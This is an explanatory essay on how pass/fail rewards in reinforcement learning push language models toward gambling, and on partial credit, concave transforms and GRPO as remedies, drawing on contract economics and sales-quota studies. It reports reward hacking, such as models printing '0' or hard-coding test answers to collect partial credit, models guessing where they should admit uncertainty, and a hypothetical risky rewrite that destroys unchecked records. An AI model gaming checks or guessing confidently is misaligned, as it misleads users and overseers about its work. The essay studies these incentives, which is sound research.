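# Partial credit, dense rewards and concave transforms as remedies for gambling under pass/fail rewards

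## Why a pass mark makes gambling pay

In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail reward gives an agent 1 if its result meets a fixed mark and 0 otherwise. When a safe strategy would fall short of the mark, the agent gains by gambling, because a near miss and a disaster both earn 0. Proposed remedies include partial credit for unfinished work, rewards during the task, models that grade individual steps, and concave transforms, which make the reward rise more slowly at higher scores.

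In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The algorithm does this by changing the agent's policy, the rule that gives each possible action its probability in each situation. A language model is itself a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next word and so to every whole answer. A policy acts partly at random, so its worth is its expected reward, which is the average of the rewards for all possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability.

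Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, work out this sum for a pass/fail reward. Wrong answers earn 0 and right answers earn 1, so the policy's expected reward is its probability of giving a right answer, and nothing else about the policy affects it.

Pass/fail rewards are common in training language models on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the method a standard approach to improving reasoning. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for agents that repair software, gives a reward of 1 only if the patch passes every required test, both those the bug had broken and those that passed before. Early in training, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of time or turns before the agent submitted anything, and at first these received 0 regardless of progress. *Ignorance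 or Incompetence?* (2026) writes the strict rule as a product, R = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K, where each v is 1 if a criterion is met and 0 if it is missed, so missing any one criterion makes the whole reward 0.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer an all-or-nothing reward because partial scores are imperfect measures of success, and a model trained on them drifts towards raising the scores instead of completing the task. They used the all-or-nothing reward to train a fairly small model, which topped the public leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across digital applications, in February 2026.

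### Ten checks, two plans

Suppose a task has ten checks and the pass mark is all ten. The agent has two plans. The sure plan passes six checks every time. The other plan passes all ten half the time and two the other half.

| Plan | Checks passed | Average | Expected pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure plan | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fair gamble | 10 or 2, equal chance | 6 | 0.5 |

The second plan is a fair gamble, meaning a risky plan with the same average performance as the sure plan it replaces. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. The agent passes no more checks on average, but its average reward rises from zero to half the maximum.

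The difference comes from the shape of the curve that turns checks into reward. A convex curve gets steeper as performance rises, so a straight line between any two of its points lies on or above it. By Jensen's inequality (1906), the average reward on such a curve is at least as large as the reward for the average performance, which favours gambles. A concave curve flattens as performance rises, so the line lies on or below it and the average reward is at most as large, which favours sure results. On a straight line, such as a reward of a tenth per check, the two plans earn the same average reward.

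The pass/fail curve is a step that stays at 0 through nine checks and rises to 1 at ten. Between two and ten checks it behaves like a convex curve, because a straight line joining those two points has a height of 0.5 at six checks, where the curve is at 0.

An agent that can choose its gamble can get an expected reward above 0.5. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, studied the pay of a worker who can add fair gambles to his output at no cost. They show that the worker gambles wherever the contract makes his payoff convex in output, and that the most he can expect is the concave closure of the payoff, meaning the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. For the ten checks, the concave closure is the straight line from 0 at no checks to 1 at ten, which gives 0.6 at six checks. To get 0.6, the agent must pass all ten checks with probability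 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at six. The fair gamble with the highest expected reward therefore also has the worst failures, in which no checks pass.

An agent can gamble in this way without any preference for risk. Standard reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, which *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) defines as selecting the alternative with the highest expected reward. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin toss between 1 and 0. It becomes risk-seeking about performance only because of how reward depends on performance, and a different pass mark can make the same agent cautious. With the mark at five checks, the sure plan earns 1 and the gamble still earns 0.5 on average.

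*Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games* (Cauwet and Teytaud, 2018) notes that in Go, a 5% chance of holding more territory than the opponent is better than the certainty of holding slightly less, and that a player who is behind should attack. The rule can be made exact for the children's game Guess Who?, in which each player narrows down a pool of candidates with yes/no questions and the first to identify the other's choice wins. Halving the pool minimises the expected number of questions, but *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* (2015) proves that a player far behind should ask about a much smaller group, whose size depends only on the opponent's pool. With 64 candidates left against an opponent's 5, the best question covers 4 of them and gets a yes one time in sixteen.

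Training programs on wins and losses creates the same incentive. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) notes that Go programs rewarded with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss maximise their chance of winning rather than their margin, and that they play suboptimal moves in the endgame. This matters little in Go, because the player's goal is to win. A task with ten checks is like Go only if nine working parts are worth no more to the user than none, and they are often worth much more.

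### The jump and the floor

Either of two features of the pass/fail curve is enough to make gambling worthwhile. The first is the jump at the pass mark, where the tenth check adds 1 to the reward after the first nine add nothing. The second is the floor, the lowest reward the rule can give, because an agent already there loses nothing by doing worse.

Removing the jump in the reward but keeping the floor doesn't change what either plan earns. If the reward stays at 0 up to six checks and then rises evenly to 1 at ten, the sure plan still earns 0 and the gamble still earns 0.5.

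Removing the floor but keeping the jump can remove the reason to gamble at six checks while leaving it at seven. If the reward subtracts a quarter of a point for every check short of six, passing only two checks scores −1. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than the sure plan. An agent that can pass seven checks for certain also earns 0, but it can raise its expected reward to 0.25 by switching to a plan that passes ten a quarter of the time and six otherwise, which still averages seven.

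Employment contracts can have a similar floor. In Barron and colleagues' model, the worker has limited liability, so he can never owe the employer more than a fixed sum. When the worker is risk-neutral, the employer is tempted to offer a convex contract because of this limit, since concentrating pay on the best outcomes is a cheap way to motivate someone the employer cannot fine.

An experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how closely training follows the jump in reward at the pass mark. Models drew boxes around objects in images, and quality was measured by how much the drawn box overlapped the true one. A model trained with a pass mark of 0.5 overlap reached 0.5 in about 78% of cases, but it reached 0.75 in only 30% and 0.9 in 2%. Training with the mark at 0.75 instead raised the share reaching 0.75 to about 63%. The experiment concerns quality above the mark,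 whereas gambling concerns quality below it, but both have the same cause. The reward is flat on each side of the mark, so training does not favor better answers over worse ones on the same side.

### How training drifts towards variance

So far the agent has compared two plans and picked the one with the higher reward, but the algorithms that train language models don't compare plans this way. A policy-gradient learner samples attempts from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, which Li and Ng analyse, the size of each shift is proportional to the reward, so a failed attempt contributes nothing.

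The learner still drifts towards the gamble. If the policy picks the gamble with probability *g* and the sure plan otherwise, its expected reward is 0.5 × *g*. This rises with *g*, so each step that increases expected reward also increases gambling. The sure plan never passes, so only gambles are reinforced. Each pass makes the gamble more likely and the sure plan less likely, since their probabilities must add up to 1.

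Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Dymetman describes as the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose the policy gambles a tenth of the time, so that one attempt in twenty passes. At that pass rate, Pu and colleagues calculate, a group of eight contains both a pass and a failure only 34% of the time. In the remaining groups all the rewards are identical, so the policy learns nothing from them. When exactly one attempt of the eight passes, it must be a gamble, and its advantage is √7, about 2.6. Each of the seven failures gets −1/√7, about −0.4, whether it was a gamble that passed two checks or a sure plan that passed six.

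*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) likens GRPO to natural selection. It sorts a model's attempts into recurring types and shows that a type becomes more common when its score is above the policy's average and less common when it is below. The paper studies noisy grading, and its types are correct and incorrect solutions, but the same reasoning applies to plans that differ in how often they pass. In the example, the gamble's average reward is 0.5 and the sure plan's is 0. The policy's average lies between the two until one plan has taken over, so the gamble becomes more common.

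However, selection can only favour behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. Rad and colleagues point out that a type with no initial probability cannot grow. Li and Ng find the same problem in a policy that always fails, which has a gradient of zero and so doesn't change. Likewise, a model that only ever follows the sure plan will keep passing six checks. The drift starts once sampling produces a gamble that succeeds, which is likely to happen sooner or later because training relies on random sampling for exploration.

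A pass mark can also lead the model away from gambling, because training raises the chance of passing and favours variance only as a means to that. If the model finds a plan that passes all ten checks nine times in ten, that plan replaces the coin toss, just as the coin toss replaced the sure plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with 0/1 rewards settles at a higher probability of success than the starting model had. The added successes can come from skill on tasks within the model's reach, but on tasks beyond it, a higher success rate may only mean that the model gambles more often.

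Guessing is the best-documented case of such a drift. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. In their example, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the point to training and observes that GRPO on school mathematics problems never rewards declining to answer.

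Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four open models on competition mathematics with a pass/fail reward. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. Training cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases, and afterwards no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any set; most refused about 1% or fewer. The result fits the theory, with two reservations. First, choosing to guess rather than refuse is not a fair gamble, because the two options do not have the same average performance. Second, all the training problems were meant to have answers, so refusing one was a real failure. Part of the drop in refusals may therefore come from the models learning correctly not to refuse answerable problems, then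 applying that lesson to unanswerable ones.

### Damage that no check records

If a failed gamble only meant passing four fewer checks, gambling would just be inefficient. It becomes a safety problem when the risky plan also has a small chance of causing serious damage. Suppose the gamble in the example is a hasty rewrite of a database, and one run in a hundred destroys records that none of the ten checks covers. The expected reward is still 0.5, so training selects the plan as strongly as it would if the records were safe. Even if a check did detect the loss, a reward that cannot go below zero could not penalize it more than an ordinary failure.

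Barron and colleagues collect examples of this from business. Chief executives who expect to miss an earnings target cut maintenance or research to make earnings look higher, accepting a small chance of a large loss. Some economists attribute the insurer AIG's troubles in the 2008 financial crisis to badly designed incentives, which led the company to take on risks of rare but enormous losses in exchange for results that looked stable. The people in these cases were responding to pay and knew what they were doing, but a policy-gradient learner can come to take similar risks without representing them, because training reinforces the runs in which nothing went wrong.

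## Paying for partial results

The simplest graded reward gives a tenth of a point for each check passed. The sure plan earns 0.6 every time. The fair gamble earns 1 when it passes all ten checks and 0.2 when it passes two, which also averages 0.6, so its lead of 0.5 under the pass/fail reward disappears. Every other fair gamble loses its lead too, because the reward is linear in the number of checks passed, so the average reward depends only on the average number passed. Even the most extreme fair gamble, which passes all ten checks with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, averages 0.6.

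Partial credit also discourages gambles that lower the average number of checks passed. For example, a reckless plan might pass all ten checks one time in ten and none otherwise, while the sure plan always passes six. The reckless plan passes only one check on average, but pass/fail rewards favor it because its expected reward is 0.1 and the sure plan's is 0. Under partial credit, the reckless plan's expected reward is still 0.1, but the sure plan's rises to 0.6.

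Partial credit still rewards a gamble that raises the average number of checks passed. A plan that passes all ten checks 70% of the time and none otherwise has an average reward of 0.7, which is higher than that of a plan that reliably passes fewer than seven. An agent that switches from the reliable plan to the gamble passes more checks on average but fails all ten three times in ten, which suits the user only if the user is also neutral about risk.

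### The no-gaming constraint

The general result behind these numbers comes from a model that Barron and colleagues published in *Theoretical Economics* in 2020. A principal, such as an employer, offers an agent a contract that sets his pay for every level of final output, never below a fixed minimum. If the agent accepts, he chooses how much effort to make, and each extra unit of effort burdens him more than the last. Effort and luck together produce an intermediate output, *x*, whose average equals the effort. The agent sees *x* and may then gamble, with no added burden, by swapping it for any probability distribution over final outputs that has *x* as its average. In the running example, *x* is the six checks that the sure plan would pass.

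To find what the agent can expect from gambling, let *v*(*y*) be his payoff from final output *y*. He picks a bad outcome *w*, a good outcome *z* and a probability *p* of the good one, subject to the condition that the gamble is fair:

(1 − *p*)*w* + *pz* = *x*

The concave closure at *x* is the highest value of (1 − *p*)*v*(*w*) + *pv*(*z*) that such a gamble can give. Under the pass/fail reward, only passing all ten checks earns a reward, so *z* is 10 and the agent's expected reward is *p*. A fair gamble starting from six checks has *p* = (6 − *w*)/(10 − *w*), which rises from 0.2 when failure means passing five checks to 0.6 when it means passing none. Risking total failure gives the best odds from any starting point *x*, so the closure is *x*/10.

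That is also the formula for partial credit. Rewarding the agent for the share of checks passed therefore gives him no more than he could already expect by gambling against the pass mark. It doesn't weaken his incentive to work either, since one more check raises his expected reward by 0.1 in both cases. A pass mark is thus no more demanding than partial credit when the agent can gamble freely. The principal, however, receives six checks every time under partial credit and either ten or none under the pass mark.

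Proposition 1 in the paper extends this argument to any contract. If a contract leads the agent to gamble, the principal can replace it with its concave closure, which pays the agent for certain what he was getting on average. His expected payoff at each *x* stays the same, so he accepts the new contract and chooses the same effort. The closure never lies below the original curve, so it still meets the minimum payment. The agent can't gain by gambling because the closure is concave.

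The principal loses nothing by the change, since fair gambles never added to average output, and she strictly gains if either party dislikes risk. She can therefore consider only contracts that make the agent's payoff concave in output. Barron and colleagues call this restriction the no-gaming constraint.

### Why a straight line

In the model, the principal's best concave contract is a straight line when the agent is risk-neutral and cannot be paid less than a set minimum. Without the no-gaming constraint, the principal would prefer a convex contract that pays only for the very highest outputs, because they are the best evidence of effort. The constraint rules that contract out, and a straight line is the closest allowed alternative.

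Barron and colleagues show that a linear contract is optimal by comparing a contract that flattens at high outputs with a linear one that starts from the same pay at the worst output and leaves the agent equally well off. The linear contract pays less for low outputs and more for high ones, so effort earns the agent more. It also shifts the principal's payments toward high outputs, when she can best afford them. It remains optimal even if she likes risk, because it makes the agent indifferent between fair gambles and so willing to take whichever one she prefers.

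Only part of this argument applies to training an AI system. Rewards in training are just numbers, so a trainer has no reason to economise on them as an employer does on wages. The case against convex curves still holds. A curve that flattens near the top also still gives a weaker incentive to pass the last few checks, but a strictly concave score makes the agent prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same expected number of passed checks, rather than being indifferent between them.

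A reward can be somewhat convex without encouraging gambling if gambling itself lowers the agent's payoff. In an extension of the model, the payoff falls as the spread of the gamble grows, for instance in proportion to its variance. The best contract is then a straight line plus a convex term that matches this reduction. Suppose each unit of variance lowers the payoff by 0.005. The gamble between ten checks and two has a variance of 16, so it lowers the payoff by 0.08. If the reward for *x* checks is 0.05*x* + 0.005*x*², the sure plan earns 0.48 and the gamble earns 0.56 before the reduction, so the agent is again indifferent. Under the pass/fail reward, the gamble leads by 0.5, so the reduction would have to be about six times as large to make the agent indifferent.

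For a language model, the closest equivalent to this cost is a risky plan that passes fewer checks on average than the sure one. If a trainer knew that every risky plan available to the model passed a certain number fewer checks on average, a slightly convex reward would do no harm. Without that knowledge, a linear reward is safer.

### A completion bonus restores the gamble

Trainers often add a completion bonus to partial credit, either because finished work is worth more to users than nearly finished work or because they want to stop a model from settling for the easy checks. Suppose the reward is the share of checks passed plus 1 for a full pass. The sure plan still earns 0.6. The fair gamble earns 2 half the time and 0.2 the other half, an average of 1.1. The gamble therefore leads by 0.5, the same as under the pass/fail reward alone.

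Partial credit doesn't reduce the gamble's lead because both plans receive the same amount of it on average. The lead equals the bonus multiplied by the gamble's extra chance of a full pass, so a bonus of size *B* gives a lead of 0.5*B*. A smaller bonus gives a smaller lead, but only a bonus of zero removes it. The fair gamble with the highest average reward is still the one with the worst failures, which now earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Partial credit removes the reason to gamble only if it replaces the jump in reward at the pass mark, rather than being added to it.

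Adding partial credit does make the agent more selective about gambles that reduce the number of checks it passes on average. Under the pass/fail reward, a plan that passes either all ten checks or none beats the sure plan if it has any chance of success. With partial credit and a bonus of 1, that chance has to exceed 30%. Without the bonus, it has to exceed 60%, the point above which the plan passes more checks on average than the sure plan.

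A graded reward can easily remain somewhat convex, as two rewards from a medical study show. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart conditions. A larger model judged whether each answer met each of the criteria listed for its question. The "hybrid" reward gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met and 5 more for a perfect answer. The "complexity-aware" reward has no bonus, but it raises the share of criteria met to the power 1.2, which makes the curve slightly convex. It then multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on the number of criteria, so the factor is the same for every answer to a given question.

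The table applies both formulas to the ten checks, leaving out that common factor.

| Reward | Sure plan | Fair gamble | Success rate above which an all-or-nothing plan beats the sure plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Share of checks plus 1 for a full pass | 0.6 | 1.1 | 30% |
| Hybrid, out of 20 | 9 | 11.5 | 45% |
| Complexity-aware, out of 20 | 10.83 | 11.45 | 54% |
| Share of checks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |

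The hybrid reward favors the gamble by 2.5 points out of 20, and the complexity-aware reward favors it by about 0.6. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the bonus and the exponent to push answers from good to excellent, but any curve that gives more reward for the last step than for earlier ones has the side effect of favoring the gamble.

### Quotas and commissions

Salespeople's pay provides field evidence on thresholds, because many companies pay a bonus or a higher commission once a salesperson reaches a quota. Most of this evidence concerns the timing of sales rather than risk, but Barron and colleagues prove that the two problems are mathematically the same in their model. Choosing what fraction of the year to spend at each level of sales is equivalent to choosing how likely each level should be.

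Suppose a salesperson averages six sales a month and earns a bonus in any month with ten. If he sells six every month, he never earns it. By delaying some orders and hurrying others, he can alternate between months of ten and months of two and earn the bonus half the time. This is as often as he would earn it with the fair gamble, but it doesn't depend on chance. The two are equivalent only if the contract applies the same rule in every period. Paying only on the yearly total would remove the incentive to bunch sales.

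*Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) found this bunching in the accounts of manufacturing firms, where salespeople's and executives' pay typically doesn't rise evenly with revenue. Sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year, and lower at its beginning, than in the middle, even after accounting for normal seasonal variation. The pattern fits the theory, but sales figures for whole firms can't distinguish between staff moving orders and staff working harder as the deadline approached.

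*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) uses records of individual deals at a large vendor of business software, where the commission rate rose with a salesperson's sales. According to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), the data cover close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each. Under such a plan, four deals in one quarter pay more than one deal in each of four quarters.

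For every deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount given to close it at the best time for the salesperson. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing paid them most, and this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. A reader of Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry objected that such discounts come mainly from managers, who approve them to increase quarterly totals. That could explain generous discounts at the end of every quarter, but it explains less well why discounts follow a salesperson's own commission.

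Despite these losses, the vendor may have chosen the right plan. Kwak points out that steep commissions may draw enough extra work from salespeople to outweigh the cost. Two companies that changed their plans provide some evidence on this question.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to switch from a lump-sum bonus for reaching a quarterly quota to a commission on every sale above a lower quota. They set the lower quota so that a team reaching the old one would earn the same as before. Across 458 sales territories and three years of monthly data, the change raised sales productivity by about 24%, with the largest gains among the least able salespeople. Under both plans, salespeople brought sales forward when they were close to the quota and put them off when they were unlikely to reach it, but less so under the commission.

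The games shrank but didn't disappear, probably because the new plan still had a floor. A similar reward for the ten checks would pay nothing for the first five and 0.2 for each one after that. The sure plan would earn 0.2 and the fair gamble 0.5, so the gamble's lead would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The study followed one company before and after the change, so other developments may account for part of the gain.

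The economists Misra and Nair helped managers at a contact lens manufacturer design a plan with no quota. Revenue rose by 9% after the company introduced it at the start of 2009, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). Both cases suggest that a company can drop a threshold without losing effort, although neither separates the effect of gambling from that of better motivation among people who had no hope of reaching the quota.

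*Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests* (Gaba and Kalra, 1999) reports laboratory experiments in which people chose between groups of customers with the same average sales but different spreads. With few exceptions, they tended to pick the riskier group when the quota was high and the safer one when it was low. Because pay jumps at the quota, even a cautious person can do better with the risky customers when the quota is high. The experiments varied the height of the quota, so they are direct evidence about pass marks but only indirect evidence about partial credit.

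### From contracts to training

The theory applies to AI training only if the score measures whatever the agent is gambling with. In the earlier example of a hasty database rewrite that sometimes destroys records, no check covers the records. Partial credit gives the rewrite and the sure plan 0.6 each, so the agent has no reason to avoid the rewrite.

The pharmaceutical company's salespeople visited pharmacies, where they booked orders that counted towards their pay, and doctors, whose prescriptions they couldn't trace to particular sales. Kishore and colleagues found that the commission plan led to more neglect of tasks that earned nothing directly than the bonus plan did. A salesperson who had reached the bonus quota could turn to unpaid work without losing income, but under the commission plan another sale always earned more. Partial credit could similarly lead a model to neglect whatever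 the checks don't cover, since it rewards each additional check passed and nothing else.

A score can also rise linearly with the number of checks passed but not with the amount of work done. If all ten tests fail until a program compiles, a nearly working program that doesn't compile gets the same score as an empty file. The agent then faces a pass/fail threshold at compilation, whatever the formula for partial credit.

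The model also assumes that the agent sees his intermediate output before he gambles, whereas a language model often commits to an approach before it knows how many checks a careful attempt would pass. This difference matters less, because Barron and colleagues also analyse a version in which the agent takes his risk first, like an entrepreneur choosing between a solid project and a long shot, and find that a reward linear in output is still optimal.

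The theory also assumes that the agent finds the plan with the highest expected reward, which a training algorithm may not do. Under partial credit, expected reward is 0.6 no matter how often the policy gambles, so training pushes it neither towards the gamble nor away from it. If a model had already learned to gamble under a pass mark, switching to partial credit would not train it to stop unless its gambles passed fewer checks on average.

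GRPO doesn't maximise expected reward exactly, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that seven of eight attempts follow the sure plan, and the eighth takes the gamble that passes all ten checks with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4. The gamble scores 0.4 more than the sure plan if it succeeds and 0.6 less if it fails. But after the division, its advantage has the same size in both cases, +√7 or −√7 (about 2.6). Since the gamble succeeds more often than it fails, its average advantage is 0.2 × √7, or about 0.5, and training makes the gamble more common.

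The effect is stronger for plans that usually do slightly better and occasionally collapse. A plan that passes seven checks with probability 6/7 and none with probability 1/7 also averages six. In the same group of eight, its average advantage is about 1.9. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, both gambles would have an average advantage of zero. A linear score therefore removes the incentive to gamble from the reward, but GRPO's division can partly restore it.

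Training experiments give more evidence about learning speed and accuracy than about risk. Ahmadi and colleagues scored 6,000 answers that their model had produced during training, six for each of 1,000 prompts, under eight candidate rewards. The pass/fail reward was above zero for only 21 answers, or 0.35%. It was zero even for answers that had earned 92%, 89% and 88% of the available points. Four graded rewards, including a linear one and the two they proposed, were above zero for 62.2%. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all receive the same reward, so with pass/fail scoring it could have learned from at most 21 of the 1,000 prompts.

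That comparison shows how much information the pass mark leaves out, but not what a model trained on the pass/fail reward would have learned, because the authors didn't train one. They trained models on several graded rewards and tested them on 500 questions. Accuracy was 36.2% before this training and rose to 50.2% with the complexity-aware reward, 49.8% with the hybrid one, and only 39.6% with a plain weighted sum of the criteria.

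The two rewards that keep some incentive to gamble did better than the weighted sum, which is close to linear. The weighted sum also weighted the criteria differently, so the shape of the curve may not explain the gap. Still, a trainer who looked only at accuracy would have picked a convex reward.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter, once with a pass/fail reward and once with a graded one. The pass/fail reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, while the graded reward measured the overlap in words between the answer and the reference. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model trained with the graded reward scored 48.2 on exact matches, compared with 48.0 for the model trained with the pass/fail reward.

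Despite the near-tie, results differed by task. The graded reward helped on factual questions, raising the score on the hardest set from 21.1 to 22.9. It hurt on arithmetic and financial questions, where an answer can share most of its text with the reference and still have a wrong digit. Partial credit may also have helped less here than in the medical study. The untrained model already answered 28% of the questions correctly without tools, so the exact-match reward was informative from the start.

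Both training studies recorded how many answers were right but did not measure risk-taking. That number can rise because the model is more skilled or because it chooses better gambles. A direct test would be to train the same model under each reward on tasks that offer both a sure plan and a fair gamble, then count how often it gambles, much as Gaba and Kalra did with people.

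## Collecting credit on the easy checks

Partial credit creates two problems. An agent can fake a check, getting the credit without doing the work the check was meant to detect. For example, it can write a program that recognises a test's input and prints the expected output. An agent can also settle, passing the easy checks honestly but not attempting the rest of the task, because attempting the whole task would risk the easy credit. Better checks can stop faking but not settling, because an agent that settles has done the work it gets credit for.

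With the ten checks, an agent that passes six and hard-codes the answers to two more earns 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from faking. An agent that settles for six when it had a reasonable chance of passing all ten earns 0.6. Whether settling is a failure depends on what the user needs, since six working features of a program may be worth having but six-tenths of a proof usually isn't.

### Programs that print "0"

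In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) describe a method for training models to write code in less common programming languages. Their standard reward is pass/fail, and a program passes only if it gives the right output on every test. They also tried a more generous rule when training Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve problems from the competition site Codeforces in Lua. A program that finished without an error but gave wrong output earned 0.2, and a full pass still earned 1.

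| Reward in training | Success on held-out Codeforces problems | Success on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

The Codeforces gap is stronger evidence than the gap on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. Two other pass/fail runs with the same main settings scored 19.87% and 21.58% on LiveCodeBench, so chance could explain part of the gap there. The model still learned with partial credit, since both runs that used it improved on the 11% of LiveCodeBench problems the model solved in Lua before training.

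During training, the reward for programs that merely ran rose faster than the reward for full passes. In the outputs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues inspected, the model often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance one that only printed "0". They also tried giving credit for passing just the public tests, and models learned to hard-code the answers to those tests.

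Printing "0" is faking, because credit for running makes sense only as a reward for progress towards a solution, and a program that prints "0" has made none. It is also settling, because it gives up any real chance of the full reward. Suppose an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, runs but gives wrong output 40% of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. Under the pass/fail reward, the honest attempt would have the higher expected reward, 0.1 compared with 0.

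An honest attempt earns more on average than printing "0" only if its chance of passing is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. The 0.2 does little harm to a model that is fluent in the language, because its programs rarely crash. But it can discourage honest attempts by a model that barely knows the language, which crashes often and most needs the extra feedback.

The experiment is weaker evidence about credit for each test passed, because a flat 0.2 for any program that runs leaves most of the jump in reward at the pass mark. With the ten checks, the sure plan would earn 0.2 and the fair gamble 0.6, a lead of 0.4 compared with 0.5 under the pass/fail reward. The rule therefore gives the model a reason to settle for a program that merely runs, but it only slightly weakens the incentive to gamble.

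It may also have been unnecessary, because pass/fail training in the same project worked in languages where the model started with almost no successes. A success rate of 0.09% was enough to start learning, even though every reward was zero for the first several steps in Fortran and OCaml. That success rate is lower than the 0.35% of answers that earned any credit under pass/fail scoring in the medical study by Ahmadi and colleagues.

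### An honest attempt is also a gamble

Ordinary partial credit can also lead an agent to settle. Suppose a redesign has a 40% chance of passing all ten checks and otherwise passes only one. Its expected partial credit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, less than the sure plan's 0.6, so training discourages it. Training would discourage a reckless rewrite with the same odds just as strongly, because the score depends only on how many checks pass. The score leaves out what makes an attempt reckless rather than merely ambitious, such as whether a failure does other damage or whether the agent reports it.

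Rejecting the redesign may be right as a single decision, since it passes 4.6 checks on average and the sure plan passes six. In training, however, each decision also affects what the agent practises. If practice raised the redesign's success rate to 60%, its expected reward would be 0.64, higher than the sure plan's. The two plans break even when that rate is about 56%. Below it, training with partial credit makes the redesign less common, so the agent may never get the practice it needs. Under the pass/fail reward, the redesign's expected reward is 0.4 and the sure plan's is 0, so training makes the redesign more common from the start.

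The incentive against reckless gambles therefore also discourages ambitious attempts, most strongly on hard tasks, where even a good attempt usually fails.

### How training stalls on a middling answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a policy can stall on a mediocre answer even when it already produces the best one occasionally. Their main theorem concerns a simplified model with a single prompt and a finite list of possible answers. Each answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, so bad luck in sampling plays no part. If the answers have nothing in common, the logit of answer *y* changes at the rate

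π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*)

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *V* is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of giving an answer that passes six of ten checks, a 1% chance of giving one that passes all ten, and a 9% chance of giving one that passes none. Under partial credit, its average reward is 0.55. The six-check answer is only 0.05 above average, but its logit rises at a rate of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The full pass is 0.45 above average, yet its logit rises at only 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the full pass at first becomes even rarer. As the six-check answer approaches certainty, the average approaches 0.6 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the policy takes a long time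 to switch to the full pass.

Theorem 1 compares training on the true reward with training on an altered reward that gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, training on the true reward can take longer to reach it by any margin. In the proof, where π₀ is the best answer's initial probability, training on the altered reward takes time at most proportional to 1/π₀, while escaping the mediocre answer under the true reward takes time at least proportional to (1/π₀)^(14/13). The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, since making the best answer a thousand times rarer multiplies it by only about 1.7.

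Shang and colleagues also simulated the process with a reward of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for three others. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 50%, and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%. Each time, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. It stalled longest when the best answer started at 5%. When they cut the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

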